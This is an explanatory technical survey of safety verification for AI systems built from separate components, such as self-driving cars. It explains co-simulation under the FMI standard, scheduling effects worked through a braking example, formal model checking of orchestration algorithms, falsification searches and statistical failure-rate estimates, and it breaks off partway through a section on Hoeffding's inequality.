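# Co-simulation and integrated formal models for verifying AI systems assembled from separate components

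## The systems, the safety questions and the two approaches

Many systems that use artificial intelligence consist of parts that different teams or companies built separately. In a self-driving car, for instance, a neural network turns camera images into a list of nearby objects, a planner uses the list to choose a path, and a control program works the steering and brakes. A system like this, in which each component feeds the next, is a composite pipeline. Engineers have two main ways to check whether a composite pipeline is safe before it goes on the road. Co-simulation runs every component in its own simulator and passes values between the simulators at set times. Each co-simulation produces one run of the whole system. An integrated formal model describes all the components and their environment in a single mathematical form, and a software tool then reasons about all the model's possible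 behaviors.

### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the typical system to four components. A sensor, here a camera, takes an image of the system's current state and its surroundings. A perception network estimates the state from the image. A controller (in larger systems, a planner followed by a controller) turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, the laws by which the machine moves, determine its new state under that command, and the camera takes the next image there. The paper's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Its state includes the cross-track error, the sideways distance from the centre line, which the network has to estimate from the image.

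This arrangement is a closed loop, because the system's actions change its next sensor readings. One error can therefore lead to more errors. If the network estimates that the aircraft is a metre further left than it is, the controller steers right, the aircraft drifts off centre, and the next picture is taken from a position that may be rare in the network's training data. A good estimate a moment later can also correct a bad one. Testing on a fixed set of photographs captures neither effect, so a network's accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of where the aircraft will end up.

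Real driving systems have more components. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, treats Apollo and Autoware as typical. Both split the work among perception, prediction, planning and control modules that send each other messages. For example, the perception module publishes a bounding box for each object it detects, and the planner reads the boxes. In end-to-end designs, one network turns images directly into steering commands, so there are no such messages to inspect. The learned component can also be the controller. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared conventional and learned controllers for the same machines and found that the models with learned controllers had on average 20.5% more connections between their blocks.

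### Why parts that pass their own tests can fail together

A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but safety is a property of the whole system. Shin gives an example in which a planner is reliable and the system is still unsafe. Glare leads a perception module to label a pedestrian as a shadow, and the planner correctly follows its rule to drive through shadows. Even with more training data, no perception module will be right in every case, and Shin attributes the fault to a design that lets the planner treat a doubtful label as certain.

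That case is invented, but a real one occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time the path predictor discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it mostly predicted that she would stay still, and at other times that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. A separate rule then delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. By the end of that second, the system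 could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and its designers had programmed it only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning in that situation.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A classifier that keeps changing its output does much less harm when the predictor keeps the object's history (Uber changed its software to do this afterwards), and a one-second pause does much less harm when the hazard appears four seconds earlier. The combination of changing classifications, lost history and the pause was deadly, but it was not the only cause. The human operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, her phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators.

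Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how often errors in one module cause the whole system to fail. They ran Pylot, a driving system with separate modules, in the simulator CARLA. They added random noise to the output of one module at a time in 100 uneventful runs, repeating each experiment three times. Distorting the perception module's bounding boxes by up to 10% caused failures in 3% of runs, and distorting them by up to 50% caused failures in 19%. For the prediction module, noise of up to 0.1 m in the predicted paths caused failures in 1% of runs, and noise of up to 1 m caused failures in 45%. Most module errors therefore did not cause failures, and a module's error score is a poor guide to whether the system will fail.

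Wang and colleagues also used two existing tools that search for dangerous scenarios to produce collisions, then checked which modules had erred beforehand. With one tool, 190 of 265 collisions did not trace to a single faulty module, and with the other, 47 of 98 did not. Typically, several modules had erred before the crash. These shares depend on the threshold the researchers chose for how large a deviation counts as an error. Even so, a developer who tests modules one by one would have a hard time anticipating many of these crashes. But in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners and researchers, one respondent said that system-level tests give results easily but make it hard to find the part that went wrong.

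### A braking example

A small system is enough to show what the two approaches do. A car travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle that stands still. When it brakes, it slows by 5 m/s every second, so from the moment the brakes take hold it needs

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

to stop. A camera with a perception network estimates the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 s. The estimate may be wrong by at most *E* = 2 m either way: at a true distance of 30 m, it can be anything from 28 m to 32 m. The planner brakes, and keeps braking, once the estimate is *B* metres or less. The number *B* is for the designer to choose.

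This system has all four parts of the closed loop. The state is the car's distance and speed, the camera and network produce the estimate, the planner issues the command, and the braking law is the dynamics. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version of the same system. In that version, the car in front moves, radar, laser and camera each estimate the distance, and the software takes the median of the three estimates.

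### One run, or all of them

A safety property is a statement that the system never reaches a bad state. For the braking car, the bad state is a distance of zero. For the taxiing aircraft, it is a cross-track error large enough that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give this a precise form. Their model has a set of states, a set of inputs and a function *sim* that computes the next state from the present one:

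*s*(*t*ₖ₊₁) = *sim*(*s*(*t*ₖ), *u*(*t*ₖ), *t*ₖ)

where *u* is the input, such as the driver's pedal position or the content of the camera image. Starting from an initial state and feeding in a sequence of inputs produces a trajectory, the record of the system's values over time in one run. The model satisfies a safety property only if every trajectory does. In their own emergency-braking system the property is that the distance to the obstacle always stays above 5 metres.

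The definition depends heavily on which states are chosen as bad. A car that never moves satisfies "never hit the obstacle ahead". A respondent in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* gave the more realistic example of a system that can achieve a low collision rate in tests by braking hard and often, and then get hit from behind.

With the property fixed, one can ask several things about it.

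| Question | In the braking example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this run collide? | One starting distance, one sequence of camera errors, one value of *B* | Yes or no |
| Does any permitted run collide? | Every starting distance in a stated range and every sequence of errors within 2 m | A colliding run, or a proof that none exists |
| For which parameters is no collision possible? | All pairs of *E* and *B* | A region of safe values |
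| What must perception guarantee? | *B* is fixed and the network is still open | A condition on the estimates |
| How probable is a collision? | A probability distribution over starting distances and errors | A number, or a range with a stated confidence |

The question in the top row is a trajectory question, which a single run of the system settles. The other four are symbolic questions because each concerns a whole set of states, inputs or parameters. Such sets are usually infinite. For example, the braking car receives thirty estimates in three seconds, and each may fall anywhere in a band 4 m wide. For real images, Dreossi and colleagues point out that a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values.

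A single colliding run is enough to answer yes to "does any permitted run collide?", but answering no requires an argument that covers every permitted run, including those nobody tried. A designer faces the parameter question early on, when *B* has not been fixed and the camera's supplier has quoted several error bounds at different prices. For the question of what perception must guarantee, Mitra and colleagues describe methods that leave the camera and network out of the analysis and compute the weakest condition on the network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe. Developers can then train and test a network against that condition.

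Probability is needed when there is no realistic hard bound on the error. If there is any chance, however small, that the camera misses the obstacle in every frame, then some permitted run ends in a collision, so it is more useful to ask how often collisions happen than whether they can. Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires the car to keep at least *x* metres from the car in front in at least *y*% of cases, and the manufacturer to show this with confidence *z*.

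A verification method is sound if every system it reports as safe is safe, and complete if it reports every safe system as safe. An unsound method can miss collisions, and an incomplete one sometimes gives up or raises a false alarm. Many methods for symbolic questions achieve soundness by over-approximation, which means they analyse a set of behaviours that contains all the real ones and possibly some impossible ones. If no behaviour in this set leads to a collision, no real behaviour does either, but a collision found in the set may come from an impossible behaviour. A search for colliding runs finds only collisions that can occur in the simulated system, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

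Soundness in this sense applies to the model, which may not match the real road. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, therefore supports a claim about the real system in two steps. The first is to prove that the system is safe when it interacts with a model of its environment, and the second is to show that this model includes everything the real environment can do. Hsieh counts the camera, the perception network and the physical dynamics as part of the environment, and for these the second step often cannot be proved. The thesis instead checks it by sampling and gives an estimated probability of error. Simulators may also fail to match the real world. The workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, for which experiments on a physical testbed exposed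 gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

### The two approaches

*Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (Gomes, Thule and colleagues, 2018) defines co-simulation as simulating a coupled system by composing simulation units. A simulation unit is a black box that takes inputs and produces outputs over simulated time. An orchestration algorithm sets each unit's inputs, tells it how far to advance, and collects its outputs. The reasons for using co-simulation are mostly practical. Different teams and suppliers develop the parts with specialised tools, and one tool often cannot read another's models. A supplier may also be willing to share a braking model that runs but not the equations inside it. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard for packaging simulation units, makes this possible. Late integration is also expensive, and co-simulation lets engineers combine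 half-finished parts early. *MultiCoSim* (2025), which presents a co-simulation framework written in Python, adds that engineers can replace a crude, fast component with a detailed, slow one without rebuilding the rest.

For the braking car, one unit could be a driving simulator that renders images, another the actual perception network, and a third the supplier's brake model. No one has to write down what the network computes, which is the main attraction of co-simulation for systems with learned parts. Corso, Moss and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the complexity of such systems often rules out formal verification. Each run of the co-simulation produces only a trajectory, so any further conclusion depends on how one chooses and counts the runs.

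Unlike co-simulation, an integrated formal model requires a mathematical description of every component in a single framework, so that a tool can check every behaviour against the safety property. Unsafe behaviour in a well-built system is rare, and testing finds rare events slowly. Hsieh cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate the same death rate as human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A proof covers all behaviours of the model, so it does not depend on encountering the rare unsafe ones by chance.

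*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) shows that such a model can now combine the neural controller, the equations of motion and a learned stand-in for the camera. The stand-in produces observations from a state and some random values. The method divides the set of starting states into cells. To follow a cell forward in time, it bounds the observations the stand-in could produce there, then the actions the controller could take on those observations, and then the states the system could reach under those actions. The bounds are sound, so they contain every behaviour of the model, but they do not cover images that the stand-in cannot produce.

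The drawback is that someone has to write the model. Suppliers may withhold the equations, and Dreossi and colleagues add that engineers often build components in languages without a clear mathematical meaning, such as C++ or Simulink, a block-diagram tool. Components also have to be simplified until a tool can handle them, and *IDDMBSE* (2026), which proposes combining proofs, tests and monitoring during operation, warns that the necessary abstractions quickly lose fidelity. In the braking example, the braking law and the planner's rule fit on one line each. The camera and the perception network are far harder to write down, and the model replaces both with the assumption that the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 m.

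## How a co-simulation couples its components

Engineers setting up a co-simulation must choose how often the simulation units exchange values, in what order they advance, and what input each unit uses between exchanges. These choices can change the outcome. In the braking example, the same three components stop the car in time under one schedule but can let it hit the obstacle under another.

### What a simulation unit exposes and hides

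According to the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*, more than 230 tools support FMI. A simulation unit in this format, called a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), is a ZIP archive that holds a description file and a compiled program, C source code or both. The description file lists the variables that other software can read or set and which outputs depend on which inputs. It also has flags that show which optional features the unit supports, such as saving and restoring its internal state.

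A supplier who ships only the compiled program can hide everything else, including a perception network's weights or the numerical solver that advances a brake model's equations in time.

FMI has three interface types. A Co-Simulation FMU usually includes its own solver, so the importing tool only has to specify how far to advance. A Model Exchange FMU uses the solver of the importing tool. Scheduled Execution, added in version 3.0, lets an external scheduler trigger separate pieces of control software, much as a real-time operating system would. Co-Simulation FMUs are the easiest to import, but they give the importing tool the least control over what happens inside a step.

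Version 2.0 of the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), released in 2014, handled numbers and text. In *The Functional Mock-up Interface 3.0*, Junghanns, Blochwitz and colleagues (2021) explain that driver-assistance and self-driving components increasingly exchange object lists, images and video, so version 3.0 added a binary data type for them, as well as arrays. It also added adjoint derivatives, a kind of gradient that developers need to train a neural network efficiently inside an FMU. In the Modelica Association's release announcement, *FMI 3.0* (2022), Christian Bertsch of Bosch Research names such training as one of the new uses.

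### One communication step

The braking example needs three units: perception, which turns the distance into an estimate, the planner, which turns the estimate into a command, and the car, which turns the command into a new distance. The orchestration algorithm repeats a cycle for these units, here every 0.1 s of simulated time:

1. It reads the units' outputs.
2. It sets each unit's inputs from the outputs connected to them.
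3. It calls a function named DoStep on each unit, giving the current time and the length of the step.
4. It checks the status that each unit returns, and then accepts the step or tries again.

Within one call to DoStep, a unit may take many smaller steps of its own, which are hidden from the orchestration algorithm. In *Integrating SystemC TLM into FMI 3.0 Co-Simulations with an Open-Source Approach* (Albu, Pollo and colleagues, 2025), for example, DoStep copies the input into a model of a computer chip, runs that model's own simulator for the requested time, and copies the result out.

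According to the software documentation *FMI for Co-Simulation*, the status "discard" means that the unit computed only part of the step, "error" that it could not carry out the step at all, and "fatal" that the failure has corrupted the unit beyond repair. *Verification of Co-Simulation Algorithms Subject to Algebraic Loops and Adaptive Steps*, by Hansen, Gomes and colleagues, describes units that estimate their own numerical error and reject a step that would make it too large. Since all units have to reach the same point in simulated time, the algorithm restores every unit to its state at the start of the step and tries again with a smaller step. This works only if the units can save and restore their states, which FMI leaves optional.

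FMI also does not specify which algorithm performs the cycle. The algorithm may finish steps 1 and 2 for all units before advancing any of them, or it may go through the units one by one.

### Two schedules, two verdicts

The tutorial by Gomes and colleagues describes the Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel schemes, both named after methods for solving systems of equations. In the Jacobi scheme, all units advance in parallel, each using inputs from the start of the step. In the Gauss-Seidel scheme, the units advance one after another, each using the newest outputs of the units before it. Jacobi is faster on a computer with several processors and does not depend on the order of the units. Gauss-Seidel gives later units more recent inputs, but someone has to choose the order.

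Let the braking threshold be *B* = 14 m. The car travels at 10 m/s, so it covers 1 m between pictures, and it needs 10 m to stop. Since an estimate is at most 2 m too high, the planner always brakes on a picture taken 12 m or less from the obstacle. The last picture that does not trigger braking was therefore taken more than 12 m away, and the next one more than 11 m away.

Under Gauss-Seidel, the components run in the order perception, planner, car. Perception produces an estimate from the new picture, the planner turns the estimate into a command, and the car executes the command over the same 0.1 s interval. The car starts braking more than 11 m away and stops with more than a metre to spare, whatever the camera errors are.

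Under Jacobi, the perception unit outputs its estimate at the end of one step, the planner turns it into a command during the next, and the car can act on the command only in the step after that. An image therefore takes two steps, or 0.2 s, to affect the brakes, and the car travels another 2 m in that time. Braking can start barely 9 m from the obstacle. The table shows a run in which every estimate is 2 m too high.

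| Time | Distance if the car has not yet braked | Gauss-Seidel | Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 12.1 m | Estimate 14.1 m, no braking | Car acts on the picture from 14.1 m, no braking |
| 0.1 s | 11.1 m | Estimate 13.1 m, braking starts | Car acts on the picture from 13.1 m, no braking |
| 0.2 s | 10.1 m | Already braking | Car acts on the picture from 12.1 m, no braking |
| 0.3 s | 9.1 m | Already braking | Car acts on the picture from 11.1 m, braking starts |

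With Gauss-Seidel, the car stops 1.1 m short of the obstacle. With Jacobi, it hits the obstacle at

√(10² − 2 × 5 × 9.1) = 3 m/s.

The right schedule is the one that matches the deployed system's latency, the time from taking a picture to applying the brakes. If the real network and planner together need a few milliseconds, Gauss-Seidel approximates the real system closely and the Jacobi collision is an artefact. If the real car runs perception and planning as separate tasks that each take one camera period, the delay is real, and Gauss-Seidel misses a collision that can happen on the road.

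Many real latencies fall between these cases. With a latency of *L* seconds, braking starts more than 11 − 10*L* metres away, so the car always stops if *L* is at most 0.1 s. At 0.15 s, braking can start just over 9.5 m away and the car can collide, although the Gauss-Seidel simulation contains no collision. Measuring the latency on the real hardware and building it into one of the units as an explicit delay corrects this, provided the schedule adds no delay of its own. A latency that varies from picture to picture is another uncertain input, like the camera error.

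### Held inputs and the size of the step

Between two exchanges, a unit has to work with an approximation of its inputs. The simplest approximation is to hold the last value constant. The resulting error grows with the step, and for a command that switches on or off it takes the form of a delay. In the braking example, with *B* = 14 m and a camera that takes at most one picture every 0.1 s, the worst cases are:

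| Communication step | Braking starts at more than, Gauss-Seidel | Braking starts at more than, Jacobi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 11 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.1 s | 11 m | 9 m |
| 0.2 s | 10 m | 6 m |

With a step of 0.01 s, the car stops under both schedules. With a step of 0.2 s, Gauss-Seidel is affected too, because the perception unit receives a new distance only once every 2 m of travel. Rerunning a co-simulation with a smaller step is a simple way to find out whether the coupling causes a collision, but it does not help if the real system has the longer delay.

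For a quantity that changes gradually, holding the last value causes a different kind of error. Suppose a separate brake unit supplied a deceleration that rose steadily from 0 to 5 m/s² over half a second. The exact speed at the end of that half second is 8.75 m/s. If the car unit holds each value for 0.1 s, it uses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s² and arrives at 9 m/s, which is 0.25 m/s too fast. Halving the step halves the error. If the input changes by at most *M* per second, then over a step of length *H* the held value is off by at most *MH*, and each step adds an error of at most *MH*²/2. A run of length *T* has *T*/*H* steps, so the total error is at most *MTH*/2, as long as the error does not feed back and grow.

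A unit can also extrapolate its inputs, for instance by continuing the straight line through the last two. For smooth inputs, the total error then shrinks with *H*² instead of *H*. But at the end of the half second, when the deceleration levels off at 5 m/s², the straight line continues to 6 m/s² before the next exchange corrects it. Extrapolating an on-off brake command makes no sense. Junghanns and colleagues report that input approximation dominates the order of the error in a co-simulation, and that more elaborate approximations can make some systems unstable. FMI 3.0 therefore lets a unit pause within a step to receive updated inputs, if both the unit and the importing tool support this.

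### Algebraic loops

A unit has feedthrough when its output depends on an input at the same simulated time. If these dependencies form a circle, called an algebraic loop, each value must be known before the others can be computed, so no order of running the units supplies every input on time.

The braking example is a closed loop but has no algebraic loop. The estimate depends immediately on the distance, and the command depends immediately on the estimate, but the command changes the distance only over time. If the planner also used the car's acceleration to set the braking force, there would be an algebraic loop, because the force determines the acceleration at the same instant.

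In *Checking SysML Models for Co-Simulation*, Amálio, Payne and colleagues find such loops before anyone runs the simulation. They draw a graph with a node for each input and output and an arrow for each immediate dependency, so an algebraic loop appears as a cycle. They then translate the graph into CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact through events, and use the model checker FDR3 to look for a path with more steps than the graph has arrows, which exists only if the graph has a cycle. In their example, water flows from a source through a tank to a drain while a controller operates a valve. FDR3 found no loop in the original design but found one after they connected the drain back to the tank.

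The usual way to solve a loop is to guess and correct. Gomes and colleagues show the calculation for a car whose cruise control aims for 40 m/s, using a solver in which the new speed appears on both sides of the equation:

*v*ₙₑ𝓌 = *v*ₒₗ𝒹 + (*h*/*m*) × [*k*(40 − *v*ₙₑ𝓌) − *c* *v*ₙₑ𝓌]

Here *h* = 0.2 s is the step, *m* = 1576 kg the mass, *k* = 1000 the strength of the controller and *c* = 0.5 the friction. The car starts from rest. Putting a first guess of 5 m/s into the right-hand side gives 4.4413, and repeating this with each new result gives 4.5122, 4.5032, 4.5044 and 4.5042. Each correction is about 13% as large as the one before. For this car, the method is certain to converge if the step is shorter than about 1.58 s.

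An orchestration algorithm can handle a loop between units in the same way. It guesses the values in the loop, advances the units, compares the outputs with the guesses, restores the units and repeats until the two agree. This again requires units that can restore their states. If the units cannot do this, the algorithm can break the loop by using a value from the previous step, which introduces a delay like the one under Jacobi.

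### Events between exchanges

Composite pipelines mix continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a mode switch in the planner. Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2017) note in *Co-simulation* that FMI was originally designed for continuous systems and that engineers have "used (or abused)" it for mixed ones.

Suppose a driver presses the brake pedal at 0.13 s while the units exchange values every 0.1 s. The car unit doesn't receive the signal until 0.2 s, after travelling another 0.7 m at full speed. *Events in FMUs* describes how the unit that detects the event can end its step early under FMI 3.0. The unit's description file states that it supports events, the importing tool switches the feature on, and when the event occurs the unit returns from DoStep with the exact time, here 0.13 s. If other units have already advanced to 0.2 s, the orchestration algorithm has to restore them. The algorithm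 can also signal a unit that is still computing to stop before it passes the event.

Rounding can also make a simulation treat one event as two. If one unit calculates a time as 3 × 0.1 s and another has it stored as 0.3 s, the two numbers can differ in the last digit. FMI 3.0 introduces clocks, variables that explicitly signal to several units that an event is happening now. It also numbers the events within one instant, so that a chain of reactions can run in order without time advancing. Gil, Miyazawa and colleagues apply these clocks to robots in *Application of FMI 3.0 Synchronous Clocks to Co-simulation of Robotic Systems*. Vanommeslaeghe, Gomes and colleagues (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet shown whether the new features faithfully reproduce established event-based modelling languages.

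### Checking the orchestration itself

An orchestration algorithm can have bugs. *Behavioural Models for FMI Co-simulations* (Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Amálio, 2016) presents a formal model of a large part of FMI 2.0 in Circus, a language that extends CSP with data. The model treats each call to an FMU as an event and defines which sequences of calls the standard permits. An algorithm is valid if it can produce only permitted sequences. To check this, Cavalcanti and her colleagues translated simplified versions of the models into CSP and ran the model checker FDR3 on them.

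The example algorithm printed in the standard failed. It has no error handling, so if the first FMU reports a fatal error on creation, the algorithm still creates the next one, which the standard forbids. The fault matters only if a unit fails fatally, but developers are likely to copy an example from a standard. Three other algorithms passed: one with fixed steps and proper error handling, one that adapts its step to how fast the outputs change, and one that restores the units and retries. Cavalcanti and colleagues also proved that these three terminate and are deterministic, meaning that the same responses from the units always give the same result. The determinism proof covers one fixed order of calls and does not compare different orders.

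Two permitted orders can give different results. Hansen and colleagues examine two connected units and three algorithms that make the same six calls in different orders. FMI 2.0 permits all three, but only one is correct. One unit was built to receive an input from the end of the coming step, and two of the algorithms advance that unit before the input value exists. When the researchers simulated two masses on springs with a wrong order, the motion was clearly wrong for some parameter values but almost right for others, so an engineer could easily mistake the error for ordinary inaccuracy.

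Their remedy is to write a contract for each input, stating whether the unit needs a value from the start or the end of the step. They then check the algorithm against these contracts with UPPAAL, a model checker for state machines with clocks. The model tracks only the time at which each value originated, not the value itself. A call that breaks a contract halts the model, so UPPAAL has to show that the model never gets stuck and always reaches the end. For units that can reject a step, UPPAAL tries different limits on the step sizes they accept, and a common step has to be found within a fixed number of attempts.

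Hansen and colleagues applied the method to an industrial system from Boeing with 4 units and 8 connections, and to artificial systems with more than 50 units and 100 connections. One test had an algebraic loop inside a search for an acceptable step, which made the algorithm too complicated to check by eye. UPPAAL analysed it in a few seconds, and they used the tool several times to correct their own drafts. The check relies on the contracts being correct, which can be hard to establish for a unit whose internals are hidden.

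An orchestration can be correct even when the simulated system is unsafe. The UPPAAL model contains no distances or speeds, so it cannot be used to check whether the car stops before hitting the obstacle. With *B* = 12 m, for example, braking in a correctly orchestrated Gauss-Seidel simulation can start just over 9 m from the obstacle, which is too late to avoid a collision.

The units themselves can also have faults. Gomes, Franceschini and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Model-Based Testing to Dynamic Evaluation of Functional Mockup Units*, tested 169 FMUs from a public collection in which tool makers demonstrate their support for FMI. They modelled the calls that FMI 2.0 permits as a state machine and generated up to 1,000 random sequences of calls for each FMU. Seventy-seven FMUs passed every test, 55 failed at least one, and 37 crashed the program running them.

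These figures overstate the number of defective units. A test counted as failed whenever a unit returned an error, but the standard allows a unit to return an error when it does not support resetting. Resetting also triggered most of the crashes, and a crash is stronger evidence of a defect. The researchers expected the results to become outdated quickly as companies improved their products. However, the tests did not check numerical accuracy, so a unit could pass all of them and still compute the wrong braking distance.

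Some of the failures matter for safety studies. In certain FMUs, a failed operation in one copy affected other copies of the same FMU, which could spoil a study that runs many simulations in parallel. Other FMUs had undeclared input limits and stopped the simulation when an input exceeded them.

The tests also exposed a contradiction in FMI 2.0. One passage forbids reading a unit's outputs after setting its inputs until the unit has advanced, while others allow outputs to depend immediately on inputs. Gomes and colleagues tested 113 units for such feedthrough and found it in 7. It appeared in units exported by one version of OpenModelica but not in those exported by the previous version. Upgrading a tool can therefore change which algebraic loops a co-simulation contains, even if the models are unchanged.

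## What simulated runs can and cannot establish

Each run of a correctly coupled co-simulation produces a trajectory. Engineers have to decide whether the run was safe, which inputs to try next, and what a series of safe runs implies about untested inputs. Their conclusions apply to real driving only as far as the simulator resembles it.

### From a trajectory to a verdict

A few lines of code can check whether the car ever touched the obstacle. Requirements with deadlines are easier to get wrong, so engineers write them in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. A monitor is a program that evaluates such a statement on a trajectory. In signal temporal logic, a common choice for simulated machines, the building blocks are comparisons such as *d* > 0, joined by "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually". For example, the designer of the braking car might require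 the brakes to be on within 0.3 s whenever the obstacle is 12 m away or less:

always ( *d* > 12 or eventually within 0.3 s ( *b* ≥ 0.9 ) )

where *d* is the distance in metres and *b* is the brake command, from 0 (off) to 1 (full).

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a car that stops 10 m short from one that stops 1 cm short. Many monitors therefore also compute a robustness score, the margin by which the property holds. The score is positive if the trajectory satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. The monitor builds it up from the parts of the formula:

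| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| *d* > *c* | *d* − *c* |
| not P | The score of P with its sign reversed |
| P and Q | The smaller of the two scores |
| P or Q | The larger of the two scores |
| always P | The smallest score of P over the period |
| eventually P | The largest score of P over the period |

For "always *d* > 0", the score is simply the smallest distance in the run. A car that stops 1.1 m short scores 1.1.

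The score for the brake requirement is less useful. Once the car is within 12 m, only the brake command can satisfy the requirement. Full braking exceeds the 0.9 threshold by only 0.1, so the whole run can score at most 0.1, however far from the obstacle the car stops. When a formula mixes units, engineers have to rescale its parts, and the scale they choose affects which runs look dangerous. A gentle bump and a fatal crash also get the same score in a simulator with solid objects, where the distance never falls below zero, unless the formula includes speed. In the calculations below, the car passes through the obstacle, so its score is the distance at which braking starts minus the 10 m it needs to stop.

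### Searching for a failing run

Falsification uses the score to look for a violation. One loop consists of four steps:

1. The search program chooses the inputs for a run.
2. The co-simulation runs with these inputs.
3. The monitor computes the score.
4. If the score is negative, the program saves the inputs and stops. Otherwise it picks new inputs, usually close to those with the lowest scores so far, and repeats until the budget runs out.

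The table covers runs of the braking car with *B* = 14.9 m under the Jacobi schedule, in which the car travels 2 m between taking a picture and braking in response to it. The program can vary the camera error and the starting distance, which determines where the car takes pictures. To keep the table short, each run uses the same error for every picture.

| Run | Starting distance | Error | Picture that triggers braking | Braking starts | Score |
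|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 m | 0 m | 14.5 m | 12.5 m | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30.5 m | +1 m | 13.5 m | 11.5 m | 1.5 |
| 3 | 30.5 m | +2 m | 12.5 m | 10.5 m | 0.5 |
| 4 | 30.2 m | +2 m | 12.2 m | 10.2 m | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29.95 m | +2 m | 11.95 m | 9.95 m | −0.05 |

In the fifth run, the camera takes a picture at 12.95 m and the network estimates 14.95 m, just above the threshold. The next picture comes too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s.

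This search is simpler than a real one. The failing starting distances form bands only 10 cm wide, and a program that moved in steps of 20 cm could skip one. Many programs also occasionally accept a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck where every small change raises the score. Simulated annealing, for example, does this often at first and less often as the search goes on.

A search can fail even when a violation exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes falsification experiments on models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter. The researchers deliberately chose properties for which simulated annealing found a violation in 55% to 90% of searches, so the other 10% to 45% missed one that existed. Guided search still finds more failures than random search. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems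 Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) looked for near misses in CARLA runs and tried small variations of each, exposing about 2.3 times as many failures as a random approach.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what a search of simulated scenarios can find in a fixed time. One of the systems tested was Autoware Mini, a compact driving system that also runs on a research car in Tartu, Estonia. In the emergency-braking scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts walking. A run counts as a failure if the car comes too close to the pedestrian while still moving, so not every failure is a collision. Each search lasted three hours and evolved a population of 20 scenarios by recombining and altering the most dangerous ones.

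The researchers compared four ways of evaluating a scenario. One used only CARLA, with simulated laser sensing and detailed physics. Another used only a simple simulator that gives the planner the true positions of obstacles. A third used a statistical model to predict a scenario's score and ran CARLA only when the prediction was uncertain. The fourth, SimFusion, predicted whether the two simulators would agree on a scenario and used the simple one if they probably would. The table gives averages over six searches, and all failures in it also occurred in CARLA. The last column shows how many groups of similar failures each method found, as a share of the groups found by all four methods combined.

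| Method | Tests in three hours | Failures | Groups of failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| CARLA | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Predicted scores | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |

Failure counts can mislead. The method with predicted scores found twice as many failures as CARLA alone, but most were variations on a few problems. The paper attributes SimFusion's lead to its predictions of when the simulators agree, but SimFusion found only 17% more Autoware failures than a version that chose the simulator at random. Most of the improvement over CARLA alone therefore seems to come from mixing the two simulators.

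### Estimating how often failures happen

In SimFusion's braking tests, 60% of the runs failed, but the search deliberately looked for failures, so this rate does not measure how often the car would fail in traffic. Statistical model checking estimates that frequency by drawing each run's inputs at random from a probability distribution that represents normal operation, applying the monitor, and counting the violations.

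Suppose that *N* independent runs contain no violation. If the true probability of a violation is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

After 1,000 clean runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Those would take almost three years on one machine at 30 seconds each, the average for a CARLA test in the SimFusion experiments. Many machines can share the work, but strictly speaking, any change to the software requires a new set of runs. The runs also have to be independent, but the FMU tests described earlier found units in which a failure in one copy affected the others.

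If violations are common enough to observe, the method can estimate their probability directly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of runs that puts the estimate within *ε* of the true value with confidence 1 − *α*:

*N* ≥ ln(2/*α*) / (2*ε*²)

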